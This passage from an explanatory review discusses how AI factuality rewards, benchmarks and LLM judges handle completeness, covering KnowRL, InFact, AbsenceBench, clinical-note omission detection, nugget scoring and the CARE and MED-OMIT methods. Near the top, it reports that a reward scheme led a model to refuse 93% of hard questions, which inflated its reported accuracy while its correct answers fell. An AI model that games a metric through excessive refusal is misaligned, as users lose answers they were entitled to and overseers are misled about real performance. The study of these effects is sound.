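Refusals can raise accuracy in the same way as short answers. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is 3*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only when *p* is above 2/3. On 500 hard factual questions, the published KnowRL model refused 93% of the time, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Reported accuracy covers only the questions a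 model answers, so it rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Rewards for informative answers

Rewards can also favor detail. In *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025), each training question has several correct answers ranked by how informative they are. For Barack Obama's birthplace, the hospital in Honolulu is at level 1, Honolulu is at level 2 and the United States is at level 3. The reward is:

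- 1/√*j* for a correct answer at level *j*
- 0 for declining to answer
- −1 for a wrong answer

If a model assigns a probability of 1 to "the United States", that answer has an expected reward of 0.58. Naming the hospital instead has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that hospital. The reward therefore favors the more detailed answer only when *p* is above 0.79.

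Training raised both accuracy and informativeness. On questions with answers at different levels of detail, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. On questions that call for a list, the share of the correct items that it listed nearly doubled, from 8.9% to 17.4%, while precision stayed at about 22%. These questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the model may partly have learned which answers score well on those datasets. Just prompting the untrained model to be informative, and to decline if unsure, raised accuracy to 71.2% and informativeness to 56.8.

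Cohen and colleagues report mixed results on ordinary questions, although they conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, precision rose from 28.9% to 61.7% because the model declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by about a quarter, from 28.9% to 21.5%.

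Chen and colleagues designed a reward for longer answers, again with *S* true claims out of *T*:

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × *R*

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* set the weights. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations, and GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with the original model's:

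| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. One reason may be that the extra 1 in the denominator favors longer answers. A single true claim earns only 0.5, whereas 20 true claims out of 20 earn 0.95. The answers did become less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law in general.

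Adding the relevance term largely solved this problem. Chen and colleagues' main model was rewarded for precision and relevance but not detail, yet it stated 23% more true claims than the original model, so precision and the amount of true information can rise together. However, language models did all the grading, and the reward doesn't measure whether a particular fact is present.

FactGRPO in the comparison above is the same method. The reproduction used about a tenth of the original training steps, so its much smaller gain doesn't refute the original result. Even with the relevance term, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, a share no higher than for the other methods that gave long answers.

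A reward could instead depend on specific facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also rewards general quality and penalizes excessive length. A checklist-based reward can ignore true but irrelevant claims, but it can only be as good as the choice of facts.

### Excluding evasive answers

Benchmarks can address the same problem by rejecting answers that avoid the question. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests models on 1,719 requests that they must answer using only an attached document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that three LLM judges check whether each answer addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in it. An answer that doesn't address the request counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true.

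In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report. An answer that calls wind energy renewable and clean but adds only that "it has some challenges too" fails because it names no disadvantage. Excluding such answers lowered the models' scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 2.0 Flash from second place to first. It had trailed Gemini 1.5 Flash by 85.6% to 85.8%, but after the exclusions it led by 83.6% to 82.9%.

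This check catches answers with almost no content, but it is poorly suited to finding a single missing fact. An answer fails only if all three judges reject it, and each judge was correct just 67–70% of the time on a test set. The judges see the user's request but not the document. When Jacovi and colleagues showed them the document as well, the judges did worse overall. If a carer asked what the warfarin note says about the patient's medication, a judge that saw only the question and Summary A could not know about the ban.

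### When precision and completeness conflict

When researchers measure precision and completeness separately, the most accurate model is often not the most complete. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula et al., 2026) had four models write 200-word summaries of translated telephone conversations, then measured both faithfulness and coverage. To measure coverage, GPT-4o listed the 20 most important facts in each conversation five times, and a smaller model checked how many of them the summary conveyed.

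GPT-4o's summaries were the most faithful, while DeepSeek-R1's had the best coverage but were the least faithful. GPT-4o also covered less than Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, even though GPT-4o had chosen the facts counted as important. GPT-4o tended to compress specific statements into general ones, while DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral 7B kept more of the specific wording but invented details more often.

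Poor source material widened the gap between faithfulness and coverage. When GPT-4o worked from error-filled automatic transcripts and translations, its faithfulness stayed above 90% on average, but its coverage fell by nearly half. One summary of a family conversation had begun by mentioning health, family and home renovations, while the version based on the automatic transcript mentioned only "various personal and familial updates". Some details were no longer legible in the transcript, so the model could not have included them. Still, a developer who monitored only faithfulness would hardly have noticed the drop in coverage.

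*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in answers to questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. But across all 15 models tested, the two scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was last on avoiding contradictions and second to last on coverage. More capable models can do better on both, even if models of similar ability differ in which errors they make.

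Accuracy and completeness conflict when the model is unsure of a fact that the reader needs. The developer must then either decide whether an error or an omission is worse, or have the model mark the fact as uncertain.

Both can improve when the model has better information, as with the veterinary reference passages in PetQA, or when training removes false claims and leaves the true ones, as UNIT-cut did. They can also improve when a model replaces a vague answer or a less useful fact with a better fact it already has. Summary A could have included the ban in place of "is doing well" without losing precision. Rewarding precision alone does not favor that change.

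## Why readers and AI judges overlook missing facts

A reader who doubts a statement in a summary can look it up in the source, but when a fact is missing, there is no statement to look up. An LLM judge given both texts could in principle search the source for missing facts in seconds, but in tests LLM judges have been much better at detecting additions and changes than omissions.

### Finding deleted lines

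*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of the problem. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. The models did not have to decide what was important or recognize a paraphrase, and a simple text-comparison program could solve every case.

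The table shows some of the F1 scores, in percent, for the lines that each model listed.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |

Fu and colleagues then asked three models to find inserted text from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleted lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code, compared with 30–74% and 29–36% for deleted lines. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code. Inserting another line by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

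Fu and colleagues propose that models overlook deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. For each token, the model compares a query vector with a key vector for every earlier token and takes most of its information from the closest matches. A deleted line has keys in the original document but none in the copy, so the model has nothing to attend to where the line should be.

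To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 mini still did poorly with every gap marked, so attention to gaps can't be its only problem.

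These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show whether current models can find deleted lines. A current model that can run code could use a comparison program to find them. Such a program would not help much with summaries, because they reword or leave out nearly every line of the source. On clinical notes, the gap between additions and omissions was still large in 2026.

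### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Developers often use an LLM judge to compare such notes with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice omissions. The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released the notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

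The test required notes that definitely lacked a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the standard, because all 98 that the researchers checked from two public collections differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore built their own pairs from simulated consultations:

1. A language model listed the facts in the transcript, and three further model calls checked the list.
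2. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave them a clean version.
3. They made a flawed copy of the clean note with one fact removed, added or altered.
4. A panel of models from different families checked the removals, and the researchers discarded those that failed.

This produced 298 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. Two models graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the researchers used the lower grade when the models disagreed. They also recorded how much of each missing fact remained in the flawed note. A complete removal left no mention of the fact, a fragment trace left part of the statement or a neighbouring detail, and a restatement trace left a second full mention elsewhere.

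Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention passed the check.

The eight judge designs combined three choices, each with two options. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. Every design used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off.

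### How the judges scored the notes

Fox and colleagues measured first whether a judge rated a flawed note below its clean version:

paired score = (share of pairs with the flawed note rated lower) + ½ × (share of ties)

The table shows results for 495 pairs and the 112 clean notes they came from. Guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when it saw one note at a time.

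| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support, completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support, completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
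| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support, completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support, completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The judge that scored 0.63 rated the incomplete note lower in only 43% of pairs. It gave both notes the same score in 41% and preferred the incomplete note in 16%.

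In practice, a judge has no clean copy for comparison. The same design flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes/no designs that asked about completeness flagged many more notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

The gap between additions and omissions also appeared when the researchers gave two of the prompts to a Gemini model. It scored about 0.95 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But with the better prompt, Gemini flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of clean ones, so the right model can detect some omissions when asked a single open question about the note. The researchers could not turn off Gemini's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

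Weak judges can miss false statements too. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot in which two judges, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, checked summaries of patient records. Each found only two of the nine hallucinations that experts identified.

### Rewording the prompt and taking votes

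Most changes to the prompt changed how often the judge flagged notes but didn't make it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Adding completeness to the single yes/no question raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of clean notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%.

Asking a judge eight times and combining its answers raised the paired score by only 0.01 to 0.05. Combining answers reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the judge overlooks the clindamycin allergy every time.

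Explicitly instructing a judge to report omissions did help a little. The prompt for the judge in Composo's own product said that omissions were not errors, and the judge flagged 16.4% of notes with omissions. Deleting that line lowered the figure to 13.1%, while the explicit instruction raised it to 25.6%. The share of clean notes flagged stayed at 12.1% in all three versions, so the instruction did improve detection, but a false alarm on about one in eight clean notes is still a lot.

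Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better on examples. In the main search, one winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. The winning prompt from an earlier search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. But with reasoning turned off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the judge had little room to do so.

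### Checking facts one at a time

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Two methods in the study replace this kind of question with questions about specific facts, like "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

The pipeline's first model call lists the important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts, leaving about 38 per consultation, and grades these by severity. The system then checks whether the note contains each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

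The other method uses GEPA's list-and-check prompt in a single call, with enough room to reason. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The researchers ran it three times and took the majority result.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
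| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Both methods beat the eight designs, but both still missed most omissions. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission and these rates held, the pipeline would flag 49 of the 200 incomplete notes and miss 151. It would also wrongly flag about 22 complete notes. The single call would flag 74 incomplete notes and miss 126, and would wrongly flag about 50 complete ones.

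Much of the pipeline's advantage came from flagging notes based on individual facts instead of an average. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points, and clean notes already varied by that much. On a subset of the notes, using the same checks and flagging 2.1% of clean notes in both cases, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

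On that subset, the researchers also separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. An ordinary judge asked one open question had a paired score of 0.57 for omissions. Adding the pipeline's fact list to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, and also letting it reason raised the score to only 0.70. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

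The evidence for listing facts is weaker for the single call. A plain prompt that didn't mention listing facts had the same paired score, 0.67, with the same amount of reasoning. The list-and-check prompt worked as a detector because it gave nearly every clean note exactly 10, so any lower score could count as a warning. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same.

The pipeline might also do well because it starts with a list of facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built the test. They respond that a separate fact-checking recipe with different prompts had about the same paired score on omissions (0.80). A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician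 was one of the paper's authors.

The share of listed facts present in a note is a poor measure of added or altered content (paired score 0.66), because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. A developer who uses the pipeline still needs another judge to check for false statements.

Neither method could find a removed fact that the note restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes and the single call flagged four, about as many as it would have flagged by mistake. For example, a note might leave a penicillin allergy out of its allergy list but mention it in the treatment plan. A check for the allergy would find it there and pass the note. That is reasonable if a doctor will read the whole note, but not if a pharmacist will read only the allergy list. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading.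 Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

The thresholds also failed on real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes with no confirmed error. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those with no confirmed error. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

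### Judging an answer without a source

A judge has a harder task when it has no transcript and must work out what an answer should contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested judges on answers to patients' medical questions. Clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 of the answers and graded the harm each could cause. GPT-4.1 had checked another 1,281 answers against clinicians' lists of required content.

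Three models acted as judges and were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one circular comparison. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

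Here too, changing the prompt mostly changed how many answers the judges flagged. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini caught 84% of the incomplete answers in the larger set, up from 68%, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. In one exception, examples raised Llama 3.3's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 with the simplest rating scale.

Checklists helped much less here than in the clinical notes. When the judges wrote their own checklist for each question in the smaller set, AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. A transcript limits the facts that can go on a checklist, but an open question doesn't, so a judge's checklist can miss a warning. Checklists written by clinicians gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on the larger set, but that comparison was circular because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete.

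When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only about a quarter of cases. For one answer about exercise, the clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it didn't mention conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Both points may be valid, but a developer who counted only the verdicts would record this as agreement.

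### How style affects human ratings

Human raters can give too little weight to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of texts by language models and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a request lowered the quality rating most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source did.

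The researchers then told five models to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although this may be because the better texts sounded more confident.

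Hosking and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but the bias they found was in the readers, so it may still apply. They asked about ten kinds of error, and omission wasn't one of them, so their results don't show that a confident style hides missing facts. It might do so, since leaving out a limitation can make a text sound more confident, as in Llama 3.3's summary of the dulaglutide trial.

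More recent evidence suggests that raters can recognize missing content when they compare summaries and rate content separately from style. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare human-written reference summaries with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long documents and European legal texts. Without knowing who had written each summary, the workers rated all six on a five-point scale for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them.

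GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human-written reference summaries on coherence, but the references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than all five models on informativeness and faithfulness. The references were also shorter relative to their sources, so length does not explain their higher informativeness scores.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found model summaries as good as human ones partly because raters gave a single overall preference, which mixes style with content. That may be true of those studies, but in this one the raters also preferred the human references overall, in 66–90% of comparisons depending on the model, even though two of the models had better coherence.

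When the five models judged summaries other than their own, they preferred the human references in 70–95% of comparisons. Differences between the tasks could explain why the results on clinical notes were poor by comparison. With six summaries side by side, a judge who sees a fact in one can look for it in the others. The human references may also have differed from the model summaries in many ways, whereas each flawed clinical note lacked only one fact. A rating for informativeness also doesn't show whether a judge noticed any particular omission.

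The human references were also more factually reliable. Four automatic methods that checked claims against outside sources scored them 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the model summaries, and the advantage was clearest for claims that required reasoning or combining information. On one dataset of science news, checking only against the source made human writers look worse because they had added explanations of technical terms, which were often true but not in the original papers.

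### Physicians and planted errors

Unlike the AI judges, physicians don't seem to be worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

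This is the best evidence that people reviewing a text don't inevitably overlook omissions more often than false statements. But it comes from one study of a different task, and the physicians were not good at finding either kind of error. In other studies that Fox and colleagues collected, people caught up to 92% of errors, depending on the task and whether they had the source to compare.

Physicians also know what a message about a drug or symptom should include, so they can notice when a warning is missing. Patients and their families usually can't. A carer who didn't know that warfarin and aspirin are dangerous together would have no reason to look for a warning about aspirin in Summary A.

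## Checking an answer against a list of required facts

LLM judges find more omissions when they check specific facts than when a prompt only asks whether anything is missing. Checking specific facts requires a list, and someone has to decide what goes on it. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Decide which facts the output must contain for its readers.
2. Grade each fact by how much harm its absence could do.
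3. Check whether each fact is in the output.
4. Report completeness and the number of critical omissions separately.

For a carer, the warfarin note has two key facts, both critical: the drug and the ban on aspirin. Summary A scores 1/2 for completeness, with one critical omission, and Summary B scores 2/2, with none. Summary C also scores 1/2, but the results should show that it contradicts the ban, since a false instruction is more dangerous than a missing one.

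Grading also separates A from B if "doing well" is on the list. Equal weights would give them the same score, but with a weight of 0.1 for "doing well" and 1 for each of the others, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.95. Under either weighting, A has one critical omission and B has none.

### From pyramids to nuggets

In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which builds the list of required facts from several people's summaries of the same source. Annotators identify the pieces of information in those summaries and weight each piece by the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its pieces divided by the highest total possible for that number of pieces.

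Suppose four people summarize the warfarin note. All four mention the drug and the ban, and one adds that the patient is doing well. The weights are then 4, 4 and 1, so A scores (4 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 0.63, and B scores 1. Nobody has to grade importance directly, but the method assumes that the most widely mentioned facts matter most, so a warning that only the most careful writer noticed would get the lowest weight.

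Researchers who evaluate search engines and question-answering systems call the items on such a list nuggets. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2003 evaluation by Ellen Voorhees. In that evaluation, assessors labeled a nugget "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" if it was useful but unnecessary. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman combined labels from several assessors, so a nugget's importance depended on how many of them valued it, much as in the Pyramid method.

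AutoNuggetizer, a recent system, uses a language model for every step. The model reads a question and a set of documents, writes the nuggets, labels them vital or okay, and decides whether an answer supports each one fully, partially or not at all.

Experts can also write the list. For *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), physicians answered real patients' questions and then broke their answers into separate statements. This is slow, so developers would like models to do it.

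Bartels, Gupta and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?*, tested whether models can. Experts extracted 498 nuggets from reference answers to 40 health questions, about 12 per answer. Seventeen models then wrote their own lists from different materials. The best F1 scores against the experts' lists were:

| What the model received | Best F1 |
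|---|---|
| The question | 35% |
| The question and relevant documents | 34% |
| The question and the reference answer | 76% |

The models were much better at splitting up a good answer than at working out what one should contain. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested had the same difficulty when writing their own checklists for medical questions.

The low scores may partly reflect the reference answers. If a reference answer recommends surgery without naming a procedure, a model gets no credit for naming suitable ones. Bartels and colleagues checked the lists for three of the questions by hand and found that the best model working from the question alone had covered about two-thirds of the experts' nuggets, though there were only 37 in that check.

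### Learning importance from past summaries

A system that checks summaries has the source to work from, so it doesn't need to know the facts in advance, only which ones matter. Doctors have been making that choice for decades in the summaries they write after hospital stays. Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR on 5,000 such stays at an academic medical center:

1. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records with the clinician's summary of that stay. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%.
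2. A smaller model learned to predict which sentences belonged to either group. It used their wording and context, their position in the record and how often the record repeated them.
3. For a new patient, the trained model ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of those 100 sentences. Any sentence that it does not cover at all becomes a candidate omission.

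To test the system, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 stays. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten highest-ranked from a pipeline that used an LLM to judge importance as well as coverage. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | LLM judge throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
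| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

OmitEHR was no better at choosing the most likely omission, but its lower-ranked candidates were much more often real omissions. It also cost about a sixth as much to run, because it needed an LLM only for the 100 coverage checks.

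The review doesn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians judged its candidates and did not search the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences. Lin and colleagues could have tested how readily the clinicians confirmed candidates by mixing in sentences that were clearly unimportant or already covered, but they did not. Each candidate also came with a short AI-written explanation of its background, which may have influenced the clinicians.

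The reason for OmitEHR's advantage is unclear too. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled, the LLM judge ranked importance about as well as OmitEHR (AUC of 0.857 and 0.820, not a significant difference). Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to what matters. If doctors at a hospital seldom record which painkillers a patient must avoid, a model trained on their summaries will learn to rank that warning low.

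### Importance for a diagnosis

A system can also grade a fact by its effect on a decision. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the part of a doctor's note that records the patient's symptoms and history. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient, finds those missing from the note, and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses. It then grades each missing fact as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

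A second calculation protects facts that are the only evidence for a diagnosis. GPT-4 groups the facts that point to the same underlying process, such as inflammation. If a group has *n* facts, each gets a score of 1/*n*, and the penalty for a missing fact is:

penalty = the larger of its grade and its highest 1/*n*

Pain and swelling in the same joint both suggest inflammation, so the penalty for omitting either one is 1/2, because a doctor who reads about the other can still suspect inflammation. Eating iceberg lettuce would normally count as trivial, but if it is the only sign of a possible *Listeria* infection, the penalty for omitting it is 1. The note's total is the sum of the penalties for its missing facts.

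In one example, GPT-4's note on a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness left out her low hemoglobin level, for a penalty of 1. The note also left out her trip to the mountains of Vermont, for a penalty of 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could become critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread.

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and broadly agreed with MED-OMIT's judgments. In notes written by larger models such as GPT-4, the number of omissions did not correlate with ROUGE or BERTScore. However, MED-OMIT's grades suit a reader who has to make a diagnosis. An instruction to avoid aspirin might do little to distinguish one diagnosis from another, so MED-OMIT could grade it as minor even though a carer needs it.

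### Setting a limit on missed omissions

OmitEHR and MED-OMIT produce scores, but neither sets a limit on the share of omissions that a reviewer won't see. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, designed a system that does. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times for importance and for coverage by the summary. CARE averages the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows a sentence to the reviewer if:

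importance ≥ *τ* and 1 − coverage ≥ *γ*

CARE chooses *τ* and *γ* using documents in which GPT-5 has already labeled the omissions. It tests pairs of thresholds, starting with those that show the most sentences, and stops when there is no longer 95% confidence that the average share of omissions it doesn't show is at most 15%. From the pairs that pass, it picks the one that gives reviewers the least to read. The two thresholds have to be set together, because when Bedi and colleagues set *τ* alone and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the share of omissions not shown rose to between 19% and 50%.

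CARE met its target on all five document collections. On radiology reports and consultation transcripts, it showed reviewers 26–29% of the source sentences. On long hospital records and biomedical articles, it had to show 62–72%, which saves a doctor little reading.

In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries. Without CARE, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0%, and the reviews still took about 11 minutes each. But the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3% with CARE, and that increase could be due to chance.

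### Disagreement about importance

CARE's limit depends on who labels the omissions. Two clinicians separately labeled the same 15 consultations. CARE failed to show 6.7% of the omissions one clinician labeled, well within the limit, but 21.0% of those the other labeled. The clinicians agreed closely on which sentences were important (an F1 of 0.91), but less closely on which were omissions (0.72). Short notes contain few omissions, so a few disputed sentences can change the result a lot.

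The clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's candidates disagreed on 70 of 250. They rejected candidates far more often as unimportant than as already covered by the summary.

These disagreements support the main objection to fact lists, that a completeness score looks like a measurement but depends on someone's opinion of what matters. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to an overall quality rating, where the opinion is harder to see. A pharmacist who disagrees with a list can name the fact that is missing or has the wrong grade, and the developer can correct the list and rescore every summary. Developers can also score the same outputs against two experts' lists and report both results, as Bedi and colleagues did.

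### Why equal weights fail

Suppose someone asks how many planets are in the solar system, and the ideal answer gives the number and all eight names, for a total of nine facts. If all facts count equally, an answer that names every planet but leaves out the number scores 8/9. An answer that gives the number but omits Venus gets the same score, although only this one directly answers the question. Leaving out the number is a mild omission because a reader could count the names. In another case, the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the altered answer described his life and reputation without mentioning the Apache.

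Wanner and colleagues use the planets question to illustrate the problem. The Geronimo question comes from VITALERRORS, a benchmark they built from 6,733 questions. Some questions had a single answer, and others were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then wrote one version with the most important information removed and another with that information falsified. The table gives average scores in percent. Recall is the share of nuggets that the answer supports, and precision is the FActScore.

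| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Precision | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single-answer | Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Single-answer | Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | Precision | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Recall, all nuggets | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Recall, vital nuggets | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

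Removing the key fact had almost no effect on precision. For single-answer questions, it lowered recall of all nuggets by 31% of its original value and recall of vital nuggets by 48%, so counting only vital nuggets made the omission much easier to see. For open-ended questions, the drops were 24% and 27%, so counting only vital nuggets hardly helped. An open-ended question had about ten vital nuggets on average, compared with three for a single-answer question, and the most important fact in a biography is hard to identify.

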